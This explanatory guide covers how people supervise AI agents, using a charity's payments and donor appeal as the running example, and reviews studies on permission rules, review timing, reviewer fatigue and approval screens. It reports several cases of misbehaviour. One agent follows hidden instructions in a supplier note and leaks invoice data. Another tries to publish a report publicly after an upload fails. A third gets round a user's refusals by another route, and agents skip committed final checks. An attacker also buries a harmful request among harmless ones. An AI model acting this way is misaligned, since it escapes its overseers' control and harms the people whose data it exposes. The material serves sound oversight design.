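Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people are safer when they write an AI agent's permission rules themselves. The 113 participants, US residents who didn't work in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 11 actions that the tasks required and seven that overreached, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

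One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer that let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

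| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people with their own rules than among those who approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than among those with automated review. People with their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved each action, but the time they saved was too small to distinguish from chance. They felt no less in control than the others.

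Most participants had made hardly any decisions in advance. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 went through under "allow" rules, so participants had manually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that took place.

"Ask" was often a reasonable choice. The spending category covered both the airport ride the task required and a lounge pass nobody had requested, so "allow" risked paying for the pass and "never" would have blocked the ride. That doesn't explain the choices about private information, where "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing useful. There, 23 of the 35 chose "ask", and they then approved 32 of the 46 requests. But they couldn't have known beforehand that no legitimate request was coming.

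Participants with their own rules approved 66.8% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything by hand. Part of that gap arises because anyone who firmly objected to sharing private data could choose "never" and then saw no prompts about it. This can't explain the lower total, though, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already done the checking, but Yan's data can't confirm or rule that out.

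The automated reviewer could not block anything, and it passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the second group's result also reflects human decisions. The gap between that group and the rule writers was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also assigned the later recruits only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the random assignment. The gaps were slightly larger among the people recruited before that change, but only 16 of them had written rules.

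"Overreach" here also means outside the task, not necessarily unwanted. Most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight. More worryingly, participants approved 24 of 56 overreach actions after answering "never" when asked about the same sort of action before the day began. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may have given in. No real money or messages were at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes.

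The experiment is weak evidence against rules that decide in advance whether an action is allowed. "Allow" or "never" rules blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered, or about two-thirds, while people refused a third of those that reached a prompt. More cautious people presumably chose "never" more often, so the difference may partly reflect who chose the rules. The "never" rules also stopped 11 actions that the tasks required. But most of the protection disappeared at the prompts, which matters for the charity because its "ask first" tier depends on them.

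### How programmers set their own limits

People who use agents daily often have the opposite problem, because their rules allow far too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts a general-purpose programming tool such as Python. The second kind of rule allows almost anything in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or of those who wrote rules. Either way, at least about half of the people who wrote such a rule had given up most of the control it appeared to keep.

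The same figures show that 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing prompts with an automated reviewer, and they don't show how many sessions ran inside an isolated test machine, where switching prompts off can be sensible. Still, the software sets aside the broadest rules when the automated reviewer is on, so Anthropic evidently doubts that they reflect a considered decision.

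Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, help to explain how people come to give permission in advance. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, described reading nothing and shipping it once it passed a test.

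Yet many of the same people reported firm limits. When asked what they would never grant, 61.7% named access to sensitive data and 56.1% named full administrator rights. These are self-reports from volunteers, and Yan's participants showed how easily people can approve at the prompt what they had said they would never allow, so a stated limit is only a preference unless the software enforces it.

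Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as evidence that a user wants the same decision in future. The user may have approved out of habit or fatigue, or because of a deadline.

### Rules that need no further decision

An advance rule can safely replace a person's decision when she can foresee and accept the worst thing the rule would allow. The rule "Small invoices can go straight out" fails that test. Rewriting the charity's looser rules shows what they leave out.

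| Loose rule | Rule the software can enforce |
|---|---|
| Small invoices can go straight out | Pay the printer up to £100 a month, to the account we already use, until 31 March |
| The assistant can share delivery details | Send names and addresses, and nothing else, to our courier for booked deliveries, until the contract ends |
| The assistant can email the volunteers | Email only addresses on the volunteer list, at most once a day |
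| Be careful with donor records | Never delete a donor record |

Narrow rules take longer to write, though software can help. With *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling agents' access, a user can type a request to let the agent see her calendar for July. The system turns this into a formal permission, which she can check and edit before it takes effect. But permissions can overlap, so removing one may not end the access. If the treasurer cancels the printer rule, an older rule for "regular suppliers" might still allow the payment.

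An expiry date deals with permissions that everyone has forgotten. If the printer rule lapses in March, the assistant starts asking again and the treasurer has a reason to look at the amounts. The date should match a real event, such as the end of a contract, or people will renew the permission out of habit.

A spending limit has to apply to the total as well as to each payment, and the software must measure the actual amount. *Janus* (2026) tested a lending agent with an enforced limit. The software refused six loans that the model had approved outside its authority. But it relied on the amount the model declared, so it also paid several loans whose declared amounts were too low. The charity's bank connection should therefore check the sum about to leave the account, whatever amount the assistant declares.

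Advance permission to send messages should limit the audience, preferably to a list of permitted recipients, because a reply to one journalist can reach a whole town if it is published.

Bans are the simplest rules to state, but they can fail in several ways. Claude Code checks bans before permissions, so a narrow permission can't create an exception to a broad ban. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that bans apply even when the user has switched prompts off. But a ban on a shell command matches the way the command is written, and a differently written command can often run the same program. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals.

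A ban in everyday words is also weak because the software must work out which tools it covers. Yan built a classifier for this and tested it on 120 tools, many deliberately difficult. In simulated bans, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. The charity can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the assistant an account that cannot delete donor records.

Finally, a ban has to hold when its author is under pressure. If she can lift it with a single click on the prompt, it is really an "ask" rule. Anthropic's automated reviewer is meant never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that must leave that mode or run the command herself. Similarly, the treasurer could make any change to the rule against paying new bank details before a phone call require the director's approval as well as her own, though an honest supplier would sometimes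 have to wait until Monday to be paid.

### Whether fifty approvals make a rule

If the treasurer has approved fifty small payments in a row, the assistant could start making them without asking. Some software already learns this way. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make the agent more likely to change that file without asking in later sessions. In their tests, the system treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer interruptions. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so many of them would probably reach that threshold whether or not they read the prompts.

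Hedwig has sensible protections. It keeps firm bans separate from what it learns, takes account of how carefully the developer reviews changes, and lets the developer inspect and withdraw what it has inferred. In a small test with an invented cautious developer, it stopped at all four changes that a judging model thought needed a check, and at two that the model thought didn't. But because Shukla and colleagues made up the approvals, the test can't show what a tired person's approvals mean.

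Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, used real people's answers about what data an assistant could share. Their system, mentioned earlier, predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy but wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people would have refused. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on the quarter of requests where its confidence was highest. Both accuracy figures cover only cases where the participant had answered "always" or "never". More than half of all answers applied to one occasion only, and Wu and colleagues left those out, so they didn't test the system on the decisions people wanted to keep making.

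Users' answers can also be mistaken. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A system that learned from those approvals would share too much.

Fifty approvals in a row wouldn't be conclusive even if the treasurer caught every bad payment. If one payment in 17 were wrong, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing fifty good ones in a row. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the treasurer caught bad payments at that rate, four in ten could be wrong and she would have about a 6% chance of approving all fifty. Neither calculation applies to a payment unlike those fifty.

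The assistant may reasonably use the record to propose a rule. Yan similarly suggests that software could detect repeated approvals for one recipient, offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. Claude Code already has a cautious version of this. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* describes a command that scans up to 50 recent sessions, counts the tool calls and picks out those that only read information. The user has to start it, and a mistaken rule can't change a file. At the charity, even reading would need limits, because borrowers' records contain diagnoses.

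The proposal should be separate from the payment prompts, where the treasurer would probably click it as she clicked the other fifty. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely sent back for improvement, but people do seem to read a plan differently from a single request. The assistant could use the treasurer's monthly accounts review to suggest a rule that lets it pay the printer up to £100 a month, to the existing account, until March. Beside the suggestion, the software should list the payments that the rule would have covered and those it would still have held, including the £2,400 to the wheelchair supplier. Until she accepts the rule, the assistant should keep asking about each payment.

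## Where to place review points

A payment is a single action, so it is obvious where the treasurer should make the decision. A longer task can be stopped for review at many points. Suppose the director types, "Run the spring appeal. We need £6,000 towards a van." The assistant has to choose which donors to write to, draft an email, prepare a version for each of 600 people, load the list into an outside mailing service, send the emails, and record the gifts. The director could review the plan on Monday, the finished email on Wednesday or a report on Friday. She might spot the same mistake at any of these points, but by Friday the donors would have read the email.

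*When Agents Act Unwatched*, a 2026 paper on reduced supervision, argues that having fewer review points moves much of the work of checking to before the run, when someone must set the agent's limits, and after it, when someone must validate the result and repair any damage.

### What each review can still prevent

| Review point | What the director can still prevent | What she can't prevent there |
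|---|---|---|
| The plan | The wrong donors, purpose or date | Mistakes in carrying the plan out |
| Just before an irreversible step | The email going out | Time wasted preparing a bad one |
| A crossing into another system or audience | Donors' details reaching a new company | Errors inside the charity's own files |
| Regular intervals | An early mistake spreading through the work | Irreversible steps between two reviews |
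| The end | A misleading report, or a bad follow-up | Anything already sent |
| Later batches | The same fault in the next appeal | Harm from this one |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends putting human checkpoints where the evidence shows that intervening can still change the outcome. It also warns about agents that keep working while a request is pending, because a refusal may arrive after they have taken actions that depended on the answer. If the director is still deciding which donors to include, the assistant shouldn't load all 600 into the mailing service. It can do other work in the meantime, and *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) suggests gathering information that would help the person decide, such as how many of the donors gave last year.

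An agent's work needs a review point wherever it would move from one setting to another, such as from private to public, because the same action can be routine in one place and harmful in another. Anthropic describes an incident at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Reviewing the plan beforehand would probably not have caught this step, because it arose from a failure, and a review at the end would have come after the report was public.

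A review at the end shows the result but may reveal little about how the agent got there. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so even a careful code review wouldn't reveal it.

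Reviewing cases later in batches is the best way to find patterns, such as the refused meetings that fell mostly on students. It can also show how much the other reviews miss, if someone regularly checks a sample of unflagged cases.

### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Reviewing the plan seems worthwhile, since it takes a few minutes and the agent hasn't done anything yet. As mentioned earlier, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That may be right, but the gap could have other causes.

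According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the only way to refuse in the plan dialogue is "No, keep planning", after which the user tells Claude what to change. Someone who likes the plan but wants one more test would therefore have to choose the same option as someone who dislikes the whole plan, even though the two refusals mean different things.

A plan also contains more to object to than a single step. If users object to 3% of steps, whether they see them one at a time or in a plan, and the objections are independent, then a 16-step plan has a 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, chance of containing at least one objectionable step. Users could therefore produce Anthropic's figures even if they reviewed plans and single steps equally carefully.

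People may also ask for plans mainly when they expect trouble. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, who often sent small changes straight to the agent and saved planning for large, unfamiliar or sensitive work. Many permission prompts, by contrast, concern routine commands. If a user removes a bad step from the plan, the agent never asks permission for it.

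The interviews suggest that people may not read plans closely. Six of the ten people interviewed described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or just approving them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. For a better test, researchers could hide a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people catch it, as Anthropic did with permission prompts.

Reviewing a plan carefully doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers each review two plans, one in an ordinary plan mode and one in Waypoint, a tool that lists assumptions and turns commitments into items to check. Agents then carried out all 32 plans with nobody intervening. All 32 results passed the functional tests, but the agents kept only 11 of the 18 commitments that developers had added to the ordinary plans, compared with 31 of 33 under Waypoint. Six of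 the seven commitments broken under the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivery in stages. If the charity's plan says "remove everyone who has opted out, then check the list again", the main worry is that the agent will skip the second step.

The extra care had a price. Reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without it.

Plan approval can also remove later review points. In Claude Code, one approval option is "Yes, and use auto mode", which accepts the plan and has an automated reviewer check later actions. At the charity, approving the plan for the appeal shouldn't count as approving the email, because the email hasn't been written yet.

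### How often to review work that the agent can redo

The assistant may work for hours between planning a task and sending the result, and it can redo that work if it goes wrong. Reviewing the work takes time, but so does redoing everything built on a mistake.

Suppose a review costs c seconds, each of the agent's steps takes t seconds, and each step has a chance p of going wrong. Someone reviews the work after every k steps. Spread over those steps, the review costs c/k per step. A mistake is about equally likely anywhere in the stretch, so on average the agent has to redo about half of it, which takes t × k/2 seconds. Each step has a chance p of causing that loss. The total cost per step is therefore roughly

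c/k + p × t × k/2.

Reviewing less often shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

k = √(2c / (p × t)).

If a review takes 60 seconds, a step takes 20 seconds and 2% of steps go wrong, then k, the number of steps between reviews, is √(120/0.4), or about 17. The reviewer would look at the work roughly every six minutes.

| Steps between reviews | Reviewing, seconds per step | Redoing, seconds per step | Total |
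|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 0.2 | 60.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 17 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

Review intervals from 10 to 30 steps work about equally well, so a rough estimate of the error rate p is good enough. If the agent makes four times as many mistakes as expected, the best interval only halves.

The formula comes from computing. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, give Young's version for supercomputers, which save their work at intervals so that a failure doesn't destroy all of it. Aupy and colleagues also consider errors that stay hidden until something checks for them, as an agent's mistakes often do. A saved copy may already contain such an error, so they recommend checking the work just before saving it. The charity could likewise keep a copy of the appeal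 files after each successful review.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- A mistake spoils the steps after it. If the assistant misspells one donor's name, the other letters are still fine, and a single review before sending would do.
- The reviewer can find where the work went wrong. If she can't, the agent has to redo the whole stretch. For that case, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an interval of about √(c / (p × t)), or 12 steps with these numbers.
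- Much of the cost of a review is fixed, such as opening the file and remembering what the task was. If checking ten steps takes ten times as long as checking one, waiting saves nothing, and Zhao and colleagues' formula says to check after every step.
- A second of the reviewer's time is worth the same as a second of the agent's. If nobody is waiting for the work, the agent's time is cheaper and reviews can be further apart.

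Zhao and colleagues tested their version on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations, and the model got about 5% of steps wrong. At each of the three prices they set for a check, the interval they had predicted was the cheapest of those they tried. A program did the checking and never made a mistake, so the test supports the arithmetic but doesn't show how well the method works with human reviewers. The error rate also varied sharply within a chain, which is a reason to put reviews closer together around difficult steps.

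None of this applies to a step that nobody can undo. The formula measures a mistake by the time needed to redo the work, but sending a corrected email to 600 donors doesn't unsend the first one. A smaller k wouldn't help, because even at k = 1 the director would review each email just after it had gone. An irreversible step needs a person's approval before the agent takes it, whatever k is.

When reviews happen at fixed intervals, a problem can also continue until the next one. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore combines checkpoints set in advance with reviews that the software requests when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent reviews its own results after ten tool calls or five minutes of work, and it must ask the user about any unclear choice with serious consequences before doing work that depends on that choice.

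### A test with 48 people

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model in *When Should Users Check?* by watching eight people supervise agents. Participants usually checked the final result and, if it looked wrong, went back through the steps to find where the error began. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

The model assigns a time to each part of this pattern and a separate chance of error to each step. For any stretch between two reviews, it adds the time to check the result to the expected time to diagnose errors, correct them and redo steps, allowing for every place where the first error could be. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the review points with the lowest expected total time. In a simulated task with four error-prone steps in a row, it placed more reviews around those steps.

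To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with reviews where the model placed them and once with a single review at the end. The intermediate reviews cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

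Intermediate reviews saved time mainly when the mistake came early. They cut task time by about 29% when the mistake was near the start and by about 2% when it was in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it was near the end.

The error rates in this study are now out of date. Zhou and colleagues gave the simulated agent a 7% to 12.5% chance of error at each step, based on agents that completed only about 30% of multi-step test tasks. They also put a mistake in six of every seven trials. With a more reliable agent, many of the reviews would have turned up no mistakes. They calculate that in a 16-step task, only the final review is worth having once the agent gets 99% of steps right.

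But tasks have also become longer. With the earlier costs and an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right, the simple rule suggests a review about every 77 steps. A 16-step task would then have no intermediate review, while a 300-step task would have three.

The model accounts only for time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory reviews for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. The model also assumes that the reviewer finds every error. In 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight participants, the reviewer failed to identify an error.

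### A reviewer who gets tired

The spacing rule also treats the reviewer's fiftieth check as being as good as her first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if it isn't. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, deliberately including many hard cases, and had software give each a risk score. Actions below a threshold went ahead, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action at review number n was

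r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the number of reviews she can do before tiring. She catches everything up to that point, then loses two percentage points with each further review until she catches only one dangerous action in five. If C is 25, she catches 70% at the 40th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan then varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer. When few were sent, the software let dangerous actions through by itself, and when nearly all were sent, the tired reviewer approved the dangerous ones.

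| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking about everything was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions. But Turan acknowledges that this result follows from an assumption about fatigue. Attention does seem to decline in practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing agents' code approved more over time and commented 28% less, though Turan's formula isn't based on measurements of such a decline. The 64% figure isn't a target for an office either, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, a far higher share than the charity's assistant should ever produce.

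The paper also reports limited agreement among three raters about which actions are risky, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The raters were personas played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona rated 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan gave the personas different attitudes to risk, which accounts for some of the disagreement, so three people might produce a different score.

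An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by burying one harmful request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, a harmful request hidden among 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time. When the software sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless requests.

A higher c in the spacing rule can account for reviewer fatigue. If fatigue makes a one-minute review count as four minutes, the best interval in the earlier example rises from 17 steps to 35. The gates before irreversible steps should stay, so any reduction has to come from the other reviews.

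### An appeal to donors

For the spring appeal, the director starts by spending five minutes reviewing the plan, which covers who will get the email, what the money is for, how the assistant will work out a suggested gift for each person, and when the email will go out. She can correct the plan using knowledge that isn't written down anywhere, such as a promise to one family not to ask them again this year. She also notices that the email is due to go out before the trustees' meeting, and changes the sending date.

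When the assistant starts on the 600 letters, the director checks the first 17, which takes about a minute. If the assistant has read the wrong column and based its suggested donations on lifetime giving, every letter will have the same fault, and a pensioner who gives £10 a month will be asked for £500. If the first 17 are right, she doesn't need to check each later batch of 17, because most of the remaining errors, such as a misspelt name, will affect only one letter. The software compares the full list with the opt-out record, so this check doesn't depend on the assistant following the plan.

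The next review point comes when the assistant uploads the list to the mailing service. A standing rule allows uploads to the charity's existing account. If the upload fails and the assistant tries another company, the software stops it and asks the director. The mailing service also holds the email as a draft, because the assistant's account can't send it without her approval.

Sending the email is the irreversible step, and ten minutes are set aside for it. The director approves the exact text, the recipients and the sending time. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when the terms of a plan change, and the same should apply here. If the assistant corrects anything after she has approved the email, even a date, the software requires her to approve it again.

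She first releases the email to 30 donors who also volunteer, since they are likely to tell her if something is wrong. The next morning she spends three minutes reading their replies before approving the other 570. A broken donation link would have reached 30 people instead of 600.

At the end of the appeal, the assistant reports how many emails went out, how many bounced and what donations came in. It's too late to change the appeal, but the director reads the report before approving a reminder, which might otherwise go to people who have already given. Every three months, the treasurer looks through the thank-you messages and complaints together. She might notice that donors who pay by cheque never get thanked, which no single message would show.

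Apart from the quarterly review, the director spends a little over twenty minutes on the appeal. Approving each of the 600 letters, at twenty seconds a letter, would take three hours and twenty minutes. If she has only ten minutes, she should spend them just before the first 30 emails go out. She can still catch a bad plan or a misread column then, and the assistant can redo the letters before any donor sees them.

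## What a reviewer needs to see

Before the spring appeal goes out, the director has ten minutes to decide whether to send it. If the screen shows only "Send email to 30 recipients?", she could look at it for all ten minutes and learn nothing more. Her approval is informed only if she knows four things before she gives it:

- what will happen, down to the actual text, file or amount
- who will receive it or feel its effects
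- how it relates to the instruction she originally gave
- what she can undo afterwards, and for how long.

An ordinary permission prompt covers part of the first item and perhaps the second. The third is the hardest to supply, because the answer may depend on something the agent did twenty steps earlier.

### A permitted file sent to a permitted person

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But if the user approves,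 the auditor gets the raw invoice rows, which the user wanted to hold back.

A reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden account, from the proposed action alone. To recognise a cumulative violation, like the one with the invoices, the reviewer has to connect the action to earlier steps or to the material that went into a file.

A reviewer who opened the attachment would probably notice the invoice problem, since hundreds of rows don't look like totals. But inspecting the output won't always reveal a problem. A photograph of a family doesn't show whether they agreed to its use, and a suggested donation of £40 doesn't show which column the assistant calculated it from.

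### An experiment with four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the screen affects a reviewer's decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests from an agent to approve or refuse, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Half were legitimate, and half broke the user's instruction, some on their own and some only in combination with earlier actions.

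Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people on each. The first, a plain prompt, briefly described the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of every earlier step. The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, held the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in a sentence or two.

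| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

With the plain prompt, people approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. That share fell by 30.8 percentage points in total, and 22.5 of those points came from giving people more information, before anyone rearranged the facts.

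The benefit of the last step, from the log to the ledger, is uncertain. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for the kind of task, its length, the order of the requests and differences between people and scenarios, the estimated difference was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger might prevent about 20 approvals in every 100 unsafe requests, or it might cause about four more. The interval is wide because only 20 people used each screen. Each person judged six unsafe requests, so the 120 decisions carry much less information than decisions from 120 different people would. Hossain and colleagues also hadn't registered their analysis in advance. The best guess still favours the ledger, which was also about five seconds faster than the log.

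Compared with the plain prompt, though, the ledger doubled the time per decision, and people refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests instead of 10. These drawbacks matter more in an office than in the experiment, because very few office requests should be unsafe. If one request in 100 is unsafe and people behave as they did in the study, reviewers with the ledger would approve two or three of the ten unsafe requests in every 1,000, instead of five or six. They would also refuse about 140 of the 990 legitimate ones, instead of about 80, and spend nearly five more hours deciding. These figures are only a rough guide, because reviewers who hardly ever see a bad request would probably refuse less of everything. The extra refusals and time would be justified to prevent three disclosures of borrowers' medical details, but not three misfiled documents. The charity should therefore keep its fullest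 screens for actions in the "ask first" tier and make that tier small.

### Four principles, and where they failed

Hossain and colleagues built the ledger on four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't rely on her memory of it.
2. Bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the actual tool, file and recipient, as recorded by software and not as described by the agent.
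3. Compose the consequence. One statement joins the pending action to its history, beginning in this case with "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows".
4. Keep every claim checkable. Each statement links to the recorded steps behind it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. The numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues plausibly suggest that a single statement may compress a long chain too much, and that the reviewer may need a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

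The volunteers also saw only correct statements, but a working product needs a monitor to trace where each file came from. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. When they withheld part of the activity record, the share of cumulative violations it flagged fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. The charity's email, bank and website belong to different suppliers, so its records would probably have similar gaps.

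The same monitor could block actions without asking anyone. With one small language model as the agent, blocking cut successful attacks from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. This suggests that software should block an action when it can establish the grounds for doing so itself. When something is missing, it should send the request to a person and state what is missing.

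### Commands without their effects

Most current prompts are closer to the first two screens. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting agents to outside programs, recommends that applications ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them a tool's inputs before it runs. This matches the exact-action screen, where people approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. The standard also requires applications to treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted source, so a label such as "read-only" on an approval screen may be very weak evidence of what the tool does.

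The input a programmer has to review is often a command that even an expert can't judge by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, someone was confirmed to have been harmed, and the rest described a workable attack or a weakness. The way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these the user had let the agent's actions go through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. One agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file setup.py contains.

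People report disasters and not the approval prompts that worked, so these counts don't measure how often approval fails. The reports still show that giving a reviewer the exact details of an action isn't enough if the reviewer can't tell what the action will do.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the command run while the software holds the command's changes in a separate area. The user sees a list of the files the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to make the changes permanent. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents themselves noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted people less.

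The charity could clean up its donor list this way. The assistant would remove duplicates from a trial copy and show the director the 14 records it would delete, each beside the record it supposedly duplicates, instead of asking "Run duplicate removal?" She might recognise that one pair is really two people with the same name. The software still has to ask before it sends an email or lets a program read a password.

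### Approving one exact version

As in the spring appeal, an approval should lapse if the assistant changes the text afterwards, even to fix a typing error.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe a design that ties each approval to one version of an action, the evidence for it and the rules in force. For the charity's newsletter, it would work like this:

1. Freeze the evidence. The software fixes the version of the charity's rules that applies to this job, and saves everything the director is about to see, including the text, the recipient list and the result of the opt-out check.
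2. Approve. The director approves, edits or rejects the newsletter. The software adds her decision to a log that nobody can rewrite, along with the evidence, the version of the rules and a fingerprint of the newsletter, which is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If she edits the text, her approval covers only the edited version.
3. Recheck. Just before sending, a separate program compares the newsletter's fingerprint with the approved one. It also confirms that she decided under the rules fixed at the start, and that the job really passed through her approval and didn't reach this point by another route.
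4. Act. If every check succeeds, the program sends the newsletter. If one fails, it sends nothing, and the job goes back for correction or a new review.

The design works only if that separate program is the only one with the mailing password. If the assistant also has the password, it can skip all four steps. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents typically run commands with access to the user's credentials.

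An approval depends on the evidence and the rules as much as on the text. If the director approved the newsletter because the opt-out check found no problems, and three people opt out that afternoon, her reason for approving it no longer holds, even though the text is the same. If the trustees decide that any story about a borrower needs that borrower's consent, the assistant can't reuse an approval from the week before for the next issue, because that approval didn't cover consent. The design keeps one version of the rules for a whole job, so if the trustees change them while a newsletter is waiting, the charity should cancel the job and start again.

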